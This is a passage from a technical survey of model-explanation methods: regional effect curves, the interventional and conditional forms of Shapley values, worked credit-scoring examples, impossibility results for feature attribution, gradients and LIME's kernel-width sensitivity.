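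The width of the bins matters even more for the spread than for the average. Suppose a model is x1², which has no interactions. In a bin from 0 to 2, the slopes range from 0 to 4 because the curve bends, but this spread can be mistaken for disagreement between rows. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the measured variance equals the true variance plus the variance caused by this bend. RHALE therefore chooses bins of different widths, wide where the average slope is steady and narrow where it changes, with a minimum number of rows in each.

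RHALE can miss sudden jumps because it works with derivatives. In the same example, moving x3 from negative to positive changes the prediction by 10 · x2, but the slope with respect to x3 is zero everywhere except at the jump, so RHALE's estimates of the effect and spread for x3 are both zero. Gkolemis and colleagues take this to confirm that x3 is unrelated to the output, although Goldstein and colleagues, who devised the example, had found the jump in the ICE curves of x3.

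### What the extra detail costs

Regional methods give readers more curves to read. For the COMPAS model, five features and four regions make 20 curves instead of five. For a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues cut the features to 12 before splitting, but five regions still made 60 curves, and a third of the risk remained. GADGET's shared regions add to the number because every feature gets a new curve at each split, whether it needs one or not. CALM returns to separate regions for each feature, as in REPID, and so needs only about eight more curves than a purely additive model. In a study with 25 participants, people answered 54% of questions about such curves correctly, compared with 34% for heat maps of pairs of features.

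Splits can also change when the data or the method changes slightly. In the COMPAS example, the PD and SHAP versions of GADGET both split first on the number of prior crimes, but the PD version split at 4.5 and the SHAP version at 2.5. The CALM paper tests stability on 24 data sets with 376 features by refitting the model on five overlapping samples. For 71% of the features, all five refits gave the same tree structure. This is some evidence of stability, but a feature that never split also counts as agreement, and any two samples shared three-quarters of their rows.

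Limited software support is another obstacle. *Effector* (2024) describes a Python package for regional effects, and its comparison with other packages, updated in July 2026, found that they offered almost no support for them. *GRANITE* (2026) treats REPID, GADGET and several other methods as special cases of one framework, which can also look for regions where features depend less on one another.

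Finally, GADGET chooses the regions and calculates R² on the same rows. Splitting a group can't increase the total squared distance between the curves and their group's average, so even a meaningless split tends to look like a small improvement. With 3,373 defendants and four regions, R² is probably only slightly too high, but the error could be serious with many candidate features and small regions. An analyst can check for this by finding the regions in one half of the data and measuring the spread of the curves in the other.

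## Shapley values and the treatment of missing features

Even a regional curve describes a group of cases, but a refused applicant wants an explanation of one prediction. Interactions make this hard, because the amount a feature adds to the prediction depends on which other features are already known. A Shapley value averages that amount over every order in which the features could become known. The calculation therefore requires predictions for cases with some features missing, which most trained models can't make.

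### The formula and its axioms

Shapley's original work concerned games in which players cooperate. A *value function* v gives the payoff v(S) that any set S of players could earn without the rest. Suppose M players join one at a time. Each adds something to the payoff on joining, and the Shapley value of player i is the average of that addition over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

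The sum runs over every set S that leaves out player i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write this out for three players. Player i's contribution gets a weight of 1/3 when i joins first, 1/3 when i joins last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one other player has already joined.

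This is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the players' values add up to the whole payoff, less whatever the game pays with no players.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a player who adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one game's payoffs are the sum of two other games' payoffs, each player's value is the sum of that player's values in those two games.

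The last axiom is the hardest to defend. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, quotes a game-theory textbook's description of it as "mathematically convenient". The axiom suits additive models, but it can make Shapley values uninformative for others. If a model multiplies independent features that each have a mean of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one value is 100 and the others are close to 1.

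*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model has several outputs, the axioms require a separate explanation of each one. For example, if a model predicts both default and early repayment, no attribution rule that mixes the two can satisfy all four axioms.

### Features as players

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated features as players in a game and the prediction as the payoff, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had done earlier. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including the local surrogate method LIME, describe a prediction as a baseline plus one number per feature. They argued that Shapley values are the only such numbers with three properties: the numbers and the baseline add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's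 number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

These three properties alone do not uniquely determine Shapley values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies them, so the uniqueness proof needs the symmetry axiom as well.

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. That means 1,024 sets for ten features and more than a billion for 30. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, uses a sample of the sets instead:

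1. Draw sets of features, mostly very small or very large ones.
2. For each set, keep those features at the applicant's values, fill in the others from rows of the data, and average the model's predictions.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts these averages from which features were in the set. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

Step 1 samples each set of s features with a weight of (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of such sets. With ten features, a set of one has 70 times the weight of a set of five. A regression that included every set with these weights would return the Shapley values exactly.

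TreeSHAP is a faster method for tree models. Its original version works like Friedman's shortcut for partial dependence (PD). It follows the applicant's branch at splits on known features and divides the weight between the branches at all other splits. The result depends on the order of the splits. The earlier tree, for example, splits on x1 and then on x2. For an applicant with positive values of both, if x1 is known, the positive x2 branch gets a weight of 0.86, which reflects the correlation. But if x2 is known instead, the first split still divides the weight equally, as if x2 carried no information about x1.

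This may be why specialists disagree about what TreeSHAP estimates. Kumar and colleagues classify it as conditional, but *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) found that its results roughly tracked the interventional ones. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) notes that the software has since switched to the interventional rule.

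### One applicant, two answers

An *interventional* value function fills in the missing features from their marginal distribution, and a *conditional* one fills them in from their distribution given the known features. We can compare them using an applicant in the running example who declares a debt of 2 and has a credit file of 1. The model f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)² gives a score of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The average score is 0.2, leaving 3.8 points to divide between the two features.

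Under the interventional rule, X2 has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the applicant declares, so (2 − X2)² averages 4 + 1 = 5. The same reasoning applies to X1 when only the file is known:

v({1}) = 2 + 0 + 5 = 7

v({2}) = 0 + 1 + (1 + 1) = 3

If the declared debt becomes known first, it adds 7 − 0.2 = 6.8, and the file then adds 4 − 7 = −3. If the file becomes known first, it adds 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the declared debt then adds 4 − 3 = 1. Averaging the two orders gives

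φ1 = (6.8 + 1) / 2 = 3.9

φ2 = (2.8 − 3) / 2 = −0.1

Under the conditional rule, applicants who declare 2 have files with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. The gap between the two measures averages 0.2, so its square averages 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23. Applicants with a file of 1 declare 0.9 on average, and their squared gap averages 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20. Therefore

v({1}) = 2 + 1.8 + 0.23 = 4.03

v({2}) = 0.9 + 1 + 0.20 = 2.10

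If the declared debt becomes known first, it adds 3.83 and the file adds −0.03. In the other order, the file adds 1.90 and the declared debt adds another 1.90. The averages are

φ1 = (3.83 + 1.90) / 2 = 2.865

φ2 = (1.90 − 0.03) / 2 = 0.935

Both pairs add up to 3.8, but a lender using the interventional values would conclude that the credit file slightly helped this applicant, while a lender using the conditional values would conclude that it hurt them.

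The difference comes from the figures for a single known feature. The interventional v({1}) is the height of the PD curve at 2, while the conditional v({1}) is the height of the M plot there, which averages the predictions for applicants who actually declare 2. Each kind of Shapley value therefore has the faults of the curve it uses. The interventional value for the file is negative because it starts from a score of 7, an average over many files that applicants who declare 2 almost never have, and a file of 1 lowers that score. Under the conditional rule, learning that the file is 1 barely changes the score, because the applicant's total debt is 0.8 lower than one would expect from the declaration but the squared gap is 0.77 higher.

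For comparison, the model g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 gives the same applicant a score of 3, against an average of 0. The interventional values for g are 2 and 1, and the conditional values are 2.45 and 0.55. Relative to each model's average, f scores this applicant 0.8 higher than g does, because the two measures differ. The conditional rule splits this extra 0.8 almost equally between the features, while the interventional rule adds 1.9 to one and subtracts 1.1 from the other.

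### From single attributions to a dependence plot

A *SHAP dependence plot* shows one feature's Shapley values for many cases. Each case is a point, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. Analysts often colour the points by a second feature to look for interactions.

If the model is additive, the interventional points all lie on the centred PD curve. In the running example, the interventional value of x1 under f is

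φ1 = x1 + x1² − x1x2 − 0.1

At x1 = 2, the Shapley value of x1 is 3.9 for an applicant with a file of 1, but 2.3 for one with a file of 1.8. The interaction causes this vertical spread. The average height of the points at each x1 is x1 + 0.1x1² − 0.1, which is the centred curve of accumulated local effects (ALE). The averages don't match the ALE curve in general, but here the plot shows both that curve and the individual differences that the curve averages out.

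With conditional values, spread in a dependence plot doesn't prove an interaction. For g, the conditional value of x1 is 1.45x1 − 0.45x2, so the points scatter even though g is a plain sum. A reader therefore needs to know which rule produced the plot before interpreting it.

### Why the axioms do not choose the rule

The axioms determine how to divide the payoffs once v is fixed, but not how to derive v from a model. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the conditional average, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Because that is hard to compute, they simplified it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional rule. For models that are close to linear, they also proposed setting every missing feature to its mean.

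Sundararajan and Najmi list several further versions. One draws each missing feature separately, so that it ignores even the dependence among the missing features. Another takes the conditional average literally and uses only rows of the data that match the applicant exactly. For the same applicant and the same model, the versions give:

| Treatment of missing features | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | φ1 | φ2 |
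|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the conditional distribution | 0.2 | 4.03 | 2.10 | 2.865 | 0.935 |
| Draw together from the marginal distribution | 0.2 | 7 | 3 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| Draw each feature separately | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Set to the mean, 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Use only exactly matching rows | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

All five are Shapley values, and each is the unique fair division of its own game.

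The method in the last row can mislead when data are continuous. No two applicants are likely to have exactly the same declared debt, so either feature alone identifies the applicant and reveals the score. The features then get equal credit regardless of how the model uses them. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this on data from 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used only three of ten features. The exact-match version also gave credit to the seven unused features, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give all ten identical values. Counting nearby rows as matches reduced the problem, but the values then depended on how near a row had to be to count.

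Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, as in the fourth row of the table, because it satisfies the axioms when they are applied to the model instead of the game. For continuous features, the four axioms still don't produce a unique answer, because they are also satisfied by *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up the model's derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the case. For the function (x1 + x2)³ at the point (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley method attributes 170 to x1 and 46 to x2, while integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36. Choosing between the methods requires further axioms. Someone also has to choose the baseline, and Sundararajan and Najmi see some use in this, since a lender can set the baseline's age equal to the applicant's and so explain a refusal only by features the applicant could change.

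### The case for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional rule is a mistake about cause and effect. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers that someone feeds into the model. The real features may influence one another in complicated ways, but only the numbers cause the model's output. Feeding in a declared debt of 2 does not change the number in the credit-file column. The effect of that input is therefore

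E[f(X) | do(X1 = 2)] = E[f(2, X2)]

where "do" means setting an input instead of observing it, and X2 keeps its marginal distribution. Nobody needs to know how the real debts affect each other.

Suppose a model returns the declared debt, x1, and ignores the file. For the applicant at (2, 1), the conditional rule gives the unused file a value of (0.9 − 0) / 2 = 0.45, because the file helps to predict the debt. The interventional rule gives it zero. The dummy axiom still holds for the conditional game, in which knowing the file changes the expected score, but it fails for the model itself. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such a value could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a forbidden feature.

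Janzing and colleagues concluded that SHAP was defined incorrectly but that its software happened to calculate the right quantity. They therefore advised against changing the software to estimate the conditional distribution more accurately.

Their experiments, which used linear models of simulated data and smartphone motion data, are less persuasive than their argument. They took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, and the interventional values came closer to this. But for a linear model, that quantity is the interventional Shapley value, so the test is circular.

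### The case for respecting dependence

Aas and colleagues instead start from the idea that v(S) should be the best guess at the prediction given only the features in S. If "best" means lowest squared error, that guess is the conditional average. An analyst who knew only that our applicant declares 2 would do much better to guess 4.03 than 7.

They therefore kept KernelSHAP's regression but replaced the independent draws with estimates of the conditional distribution. They report that this approximates the true Shapley values more accurately, but they define the true values as the conditional ones. The comparison is circular in the same way as the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, though it favors the opposite approach.

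Frye and colleagues avoided part of this problem with a test that has a natural answer. They simulated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. The interventional explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two-thirds of the time with the most noise, while the conditional ones were wrong much less often. The interventional procedure combined parts of different rows and so created new outliers.

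The detector does treat those combinations as outliers, and one could defend interventional values on that ground. But this wouldn't help an engineer who wants to know which five sensors have failed.

In a second experiment, on discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict high incomes from census data, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. The interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional value changed little. Frye and colleagues see such an adjustment as a way to hide bias.

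One could also say that the interventional value was right, because the adjusted network no longer relied on the sex column and used correlated features instead. An auditor may want to know both that the column is inactive and that the predictions still differ between men and women. The conditional value shows only that sex is informative about the predictions, which can also be true of a model whose only link to sex is through relevant qualifications.

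Their third argument is that conditional Shapley values can describe the data as well as the model. If a model matched the true probabilities exactly, the conditional v(S) would be the probability of the outcome given the features in S, so the Shapley values would describe how informative each feature is about the outcome. To test this, they used survey answers about ten drugs to predict whether people had taken LSD. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

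### Choosing a rule has costs either way

Chen and colleagues favour interventional values for explaining a model and conditional values for studying the data. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data from 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The conditional values still gave credit to body mass index, and adding it to the explanation reduced the credit of the other features. They think this can help detect hidden proxies, but admit that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same.

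They also found a faster way to spread credit among correlated features. In their gene-expression example, they replaced the sparse regression with one that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The interventional values then recovered about as many of the true genes as the conditional values of the sparse model had. The new model took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values had taken six hours. Someone studying the data may therefore find it easier to change the model than to use conditional values.

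Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that conditional Shapley values are true to both the model and the data, since they still explain the model's predictions. That seems more accurate than calling them true to the data alone.

Kumar and colleagues are less willing to accept either rule and call the choice a "catch-22". Interventional values introduce the problems of extrapolation. Conditional values require estimating up to 2^M conditional distributions, using assumptions that may have nothing to do with the model. The analyst must also decide which features count as players.

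The last decision can change the Shapley values even when the score stays the same. Suppose the lender's data set contains the credit file twice, under two names. The conditional value of the declared debt falls from 2.865 to 2.54, and each copy of the file gets 0.63. The file's total value rises from 0.935 to 1.26 because one of its copies now comes first in two-thirds of the orders instead of half. If the model ignored the second copy, that copy's interventional value would be zero, and the interventional values of the debt and the original file would stay the same. Treating both copies as one player restores the original conditional values. Aas and colleagues also recommend reporting dependent features in groups, but they add up the individual values, which would give 1.26 here.

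The number of players also explains why the values don't add up in an example that Sundararajan and Najmi use to argue that conditional values break additivity. They explain two functions using one feature each, then explain the sum of the functions using both features. If both features are players in all three explanations, the values add up, so the example shows the effect of choosing players, not a failure of additivity.

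### Attempts at a compromise

Michiels and colleagues keep the conditional value but split it into two parts. The direct part is how much the expected prediction would change as each feature becomes known if the remaining features kept the distribution they had before. The dependence part is the rest of the change, which occurs because learning the feature's value also changes the distribution of the remaining features. For the model that ignores the credit file, the file's value of 0.45 has a direct part of zero and a dependence part of 0.45.

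Their example is a model that returns one binary feature and ignores the other. In a court, the model might return whether the defendant has a previous conviction and ignore race, and the defendant should learn that it ignores race. In a hospital, it might return whether the patient has a high heart rate and ignore obesity. Michiels and colleagues argue that the patient's explanation should still give obesity credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate. The conditional value can't establish that causal effect, since it would be the same if obesity and a high heart rate merely occurred together.

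For our applicant under f, the direct parts are 4.35 for the declared debt and 1.385 for the file, and the dependence parts are −1.485 and −0.45. All four add up to 3.8, but the direct parts alone don't. Readers get more information but lose the simple division of the score among the features.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) instead keeps the interventional draws but discards those outside a chosen region, usually where the data lie. Someone has to choose that region or train a classifier to recognise it. If we keep only draws in which the two measures of debt differ by at most 1.34 (three standard deviations of the gap), our applicant's values under f are about 2.86 and 0.95. This removes the most implausible combinations and nearly reproduces the conditional result. But it brings back a mild form of the problem that Janzing and colleagues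 objected to. The credit file gets 0.28 in the model that ignores it, compared with 0.45 under the conditional method.

### Redundant features in malware detection

Duplicate features are common in some fields. A malware detector, for example, may examine a program file's byte frequencies, text strings and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look). Compressing the file to disguise it changes all three together. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves three results about conditional values for such features.

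Suppose m features each reveal the same hidden factor, such as compression, but the model uses only one of them. Whichever feature becomes known first reveals the factor and therefore the prediction, so it gets all the credit in that order and the rest add nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit. With ten such features, the one the model uses would get only 10% of the credit, and the nine it ignores would share the other 90%.

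In the second result, the features don't need to be exact substitutes. Suppose a model returns g(B) and ignores R. The conditional value of R is then

φ_R = ½ ( E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)] )

This is zero only if knowing R doesn't change the expected output. The formula also gives the 0.45 that the unused credit file received.

The third result follows from the same formula. If the dependence between the features reverses, φ_R changes sign. With a correlation of −0.9 instead of 0.9, the unused file would get −0.45 for the same applicant and the same model. An analyst who moved a detector to a new collection of files could see a feature change from suspicious to reassuring, even though the model had not changed and had never used that feature.

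These proofs are short and correct, and they describe the conditional rule exactly as its supporters define it. Giving perfect substitutes equal credit is reasonable if the analyst wants to know which measurements are informative about the detector's output, but badly wrong if the analyst wants to know which inputs the detector uses. Mohseni and colleagues also criticise interventional values, because mixing parts of different files produces programs that could not exist.

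They then tested two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, on public malware data. The detectors were accurate, with an area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well scores separate two classes, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.95 on three data sets. On one of these, they added an exact copy of each of 20 features. Accuracy didn't change, but the LightGBM detector's total attribution for the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26. The drop for the originals was 49.5%, close to the 50% that the theorem predicts for pairs.

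The match is less impressive than it looks, because Mohseni and colleagues apparently retrained the detectors with the copies included. They say they held the detectors fixed, but they also describe the trees as choosing between the originals and the copies when they split, which a fixed detector could not do. If they did retrain, the new detectors used some of the copies, and interventional values could have shifted in much the same way. The experiment shows that SHAP credit depends on how many versions of a feature are in the data set. The proof, not the experiment, establishes that conditional values can credit features that a detector ignores.

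Results with more duplicates also depart from the simple formula. As Mohseni and colleagues increased the number of injected duplicates to 100 per feature group, the loss of attribution in LightGBM levelled off at 40–50%. The theorem predicts a loss close to 100% for many copies of a single feature. They suggest that the trees use only a few of the copies. Results for XGBoost varied much more, with some groups losing over 80% of their attribution, others gaining, and a median loss of about 29%. Part of this could reflect retraining, since equally accurate models can rely on different copies.

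### Missing words and image patches

The same choice arises when the features are words or parts of an image. Suppose a language model reads "The borrower has not repaid the loan" and predicts trouble. To find the contribution of "not", one has to decide how to remove it. Deleting the word reverses the meaning. Replacing it with a blank symbol leaves the meaning open, but the model may rarely have seen one in that position. Drawing a random word from other sentences usually produces nonsense, while drawing a word that fits the context might produce "never" or "fully". Each method gives a different v(S), and potentially a different Shapley value for "not".

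*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, treats the handling of missing features as a choice of reference, which could be a paraphrased sentence or a blurred image. It concludes that every attribution method makes such assumptions. Lundberg and Lee describe the older method LIME as setting a missing word's count to zero and replacing a missing image patch with the average of its neighbours. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss using an entirely black image as the reference, which makes the Shapley calculation mix black pixels with real ones. Frye and colleagues illustrate the interventional rule on a handwritten digit. Filling in the missing pixels from other digits produces an image with fragments of several numbers, which few people would accept as a digit with some pixels missing.

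Some analysts try to avoid the problem by reading importance from a language model's attention weights, which control how information from one word feeds into the processing of another. Biccari and colleagues cite evidence that removing a word with a high weight doesn't always change the output much. They regard attention as describing how information moves inside the model, not how much each word contributes to the output. But checking a weight by removing the word requires the same decision about what to put in its place.

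## What an attribution says about changing a feature

A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant to the case, even if the Shapley values are exact. Analysts often make both inferences. An applicant who learns that declared debt added 3.9 points to a risk score will probably make a similar one and assume that declaring less debt would lower the score.

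A model with one feature is enough to refute both. Let f(x) = x², and let X be standard normal, so that the average prediction is 1. The interventional and conditional rules agree here, because there is no other feature to fill in, and the attribution is

φ(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)] = x² − 1

| x | Attribution | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | −4 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

At x = −2 the attribution is +3, but raising x to −1 lowers the output from 4 to 1. At x = 1 the attribution is zero, but the slope of the output is 2. The attribution compares this case with the average case, so it doesn't show how the output would respond to a change in x.

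The first reading fails even for g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2. The interventional attribution of declared debt under g is x1, so everyone who declares less than the average gets a negative attribution, although more debt raises everyone's score. Dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from its mean gives the slope, but only someone who knows that the model is linear can interpret the result that way. Under f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)², an applicant who declares 1.3 and has a credit file of 2 gets an attribution of +0.29 for declared debt, but declaring slightly more would lower the score.

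People rely on these readings. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical-trial eligibility rules in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' relative risk of death.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem extends far beyond parabolas. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

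- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. This is the efficiency axiom under another name.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Interventional Shapley values have both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild conditions. Conditional Shapley values lack the second property, since under g the value for declared debt also depends on the credit file. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional Shapley values but don't prove one.

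The set-up is a hypothesis test. A user picks a case, a feature and a distance δ, and wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows when the feature moves by up to δ. For example, the output might rise or fall. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any decision rule to them, including a random one. *Specificity* is the chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and *sensitivity* is the chance of accepting the second when that is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem is that

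specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and a user who always answers "rises" achieves 1 + 0. Both total 1, and no rule based on the attributions can achieve a higher total.

The theorem assumes that the background data include some values of the feature more than δ away from the case, and that the class of possible models includes functions that show either behaviour near the case and follow straight lines further out. Moderately large neural networks of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero, can represent such functions.

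The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but get the same attribution. Suppose the case is x = 1, δ = 0.5 and the background is standard normal. Model A returns x above 0.5, and below 0.5 it continues along a line with slope −0.43. Model B is its mirror image, 2 − A. Both models return 1 at x = 1 and average 1 over the background, so both attributions are zero, even though A rises and B falls between 0.5 and 1.5.

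The same failure can occur when the attributions aren't zero. Changing the slopes below 0.5 to about 3.9 for A and 4.7 for B would make both attributions 3 without changing either model near the case. In general, one can change the slope of a distant part of the function to give the average, and therefore the attribution, any chosen value. These models use only one feature, so interactions and feature dependence don't contribute to the failure.

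(The summary of this result in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is wrong. It describes the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. SHAP satisfies both conditions, and the theorem is about what a user can infer from methods that do.)

Models like A and B might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is an − 1. If the background feature X has mean zero and Xⁿ has mean m, the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1. The slope and attribution have opposite signs whenever a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). For n of at least 2 and m between ½ and 1, that range contains every value from 0.5 to 2, so the attribution has the wrong sign for more than 28% of the models.

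### Tests on eight data sets

Trained networks might still behave better than the theory requires. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of abalone) and three image data sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each and explained 20 test cases per network. Average accuracy on the seven classification problems ranged from 80% to 100%.

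They tested two tasks. In *recourse*, the user wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In *spurious feature identification*, the user wants to know whether the output changes with a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. To find the right answers, they set the feature to 20 values within 10% of its range on either side of its starting value and ran the network on each. For recourse, they compared the average output above and below the starting value. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did under 80% of a set of comparison perturbations.

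They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions at 40 cut-offs, using the signed value for recourse and the absolute value for spurious features. They reported the results as curves of true against false positives, without summary scores. For SHAP and integrated gradients, nearly all the curves were close to random guessing. Simple gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, did much better on some tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing.

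The recourse test put SHAP at a disadvantage by applying a cut-off to the attribution alone. Even for a linear model, such a cut-off will often fail, because the sign of an attribution depends on which side of the mean the case lies. The attribution and the feature's value together do reveal the slope. The sign's dependence on the baseline may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No case lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution never has the wrong sign. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the usual way of reading attributions, but weaker evidence that they contain no information about the slope. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it allows any decision rule.

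### Gradients

A gradient gives the model's slope with respect to each feature at one case. For the applicant who declares 2 and has a file of 1, the gradient of f is (3, −1), so declaring slightly more would raise the score and having a slightly larger file would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether a differentiable model is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing.

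A gradient may be accurate only for very small changes. If this applicant's file rose from 1 to 1.5, the score would fall from 4 to 3.75, but it would be back at 4 with a file of 2 and would reach 6 with a file of 3. Gradients, like DALE, don't work for decision trees.

A network's gradient can also be misleading. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider functions that are almost linear but have tiny, steep wiggles. For instance, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11, so the gradient at any point mostly describes the wiggle.

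### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) looks at a wider neighbourhood. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating the model near one case with a simple model that people can read, usually a linear one with few features. The procedure is:

1. Describe the case in readable parts, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
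2. Create many altered versions by removing random parts.
3. Run the black-box model on each version.
4. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is the *kernel width*.
5. Choose up to K parts with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and fit a weighted linear regression to them. Its coefficients are the explanation.

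Explaining a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered versions of the input. Explaining a prediction by an image network took about ten minutes.

LIME can reveal faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", a fault that no accuracy score on the same data would have revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

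"Why Should I Trust You?", which introduced LIME, acknowledges two limits of the method. Removing patches of an image can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and no linear model will be faithful if the black box is strongly curved even near the case being explained. The paper suggests reporting how well the linear model fits the altered versions of that case.

Tabular LIME is much less local than its name suggests. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses its default settings. The software divides each feature into quartiles. To create each artificial row, it picks a random quartile for each feature separately, ignoring any dependence between features, and draws a value within that quartile. The regression uses only whether each value falls in the same quartile as the explained case. A row that falls in a different quartile for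 k features gets the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width.

Sources disagree about the default width. *LIME*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, gives it as 0.75√d for d features, citing the source code, while Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d). However many features there are, a row that shares no quartile with the explained case still gets 41% of the weight of a row that shares them all under the first formula, and 51% under the second.

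In the running example, the applicant at (2, 1) is in the top quartile for both measures of debt. With the first width, default LIME gives both features a coefficient of about 2.5, even though a slightly larger file would lower this applicant's score. An applicant at (1, 2) gets the same explanation because only the quartiles matter. However, the gradient there is the reverse, (−1, 3).

The coefficients compare the case with a population, as Shapley values do, and are not slopes. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for a very wide kernel, each one equals 4/3 times the difference between the average prediction in the case's quartile and the overall average. They also prove that features the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and that for a linear model the coefficients are proportional to the model's own. For tree models, however, they found misleading artefacts.

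With the quartiles turned off, LIME is more like a gradient, but its result depends heavily on the kernel width ν. Suppose LIME fits a line to f(x) = x² around a case x0, with standard normal samples and weights exp(−(x − x0)²/2ν²). The fitted slope is 2x0/(1 + ν²). At x0 = −2, the true slope is −4, and the fitted slope is −3.96 for ν = 0.1, −2 for ν = 1 and −0.4 for ν = 3. The narrowest kernel is the most accurate, but its estimate would be noisier because 5,000 samples would count as only about 70. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports the same trade-off, with wider kernels giving more stable coefficients but a worse fit.

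The sign of a coefficient can also change with the width. In a one-feature example in Molnar's chapter, different widths lead to opposite conclusions. In an experiment in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A coefficient that changes sign must pass through zero at some width in between, so LIME can make a feature that the model uses look irrelevant. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) calls this the "switch-off" phenomenon.

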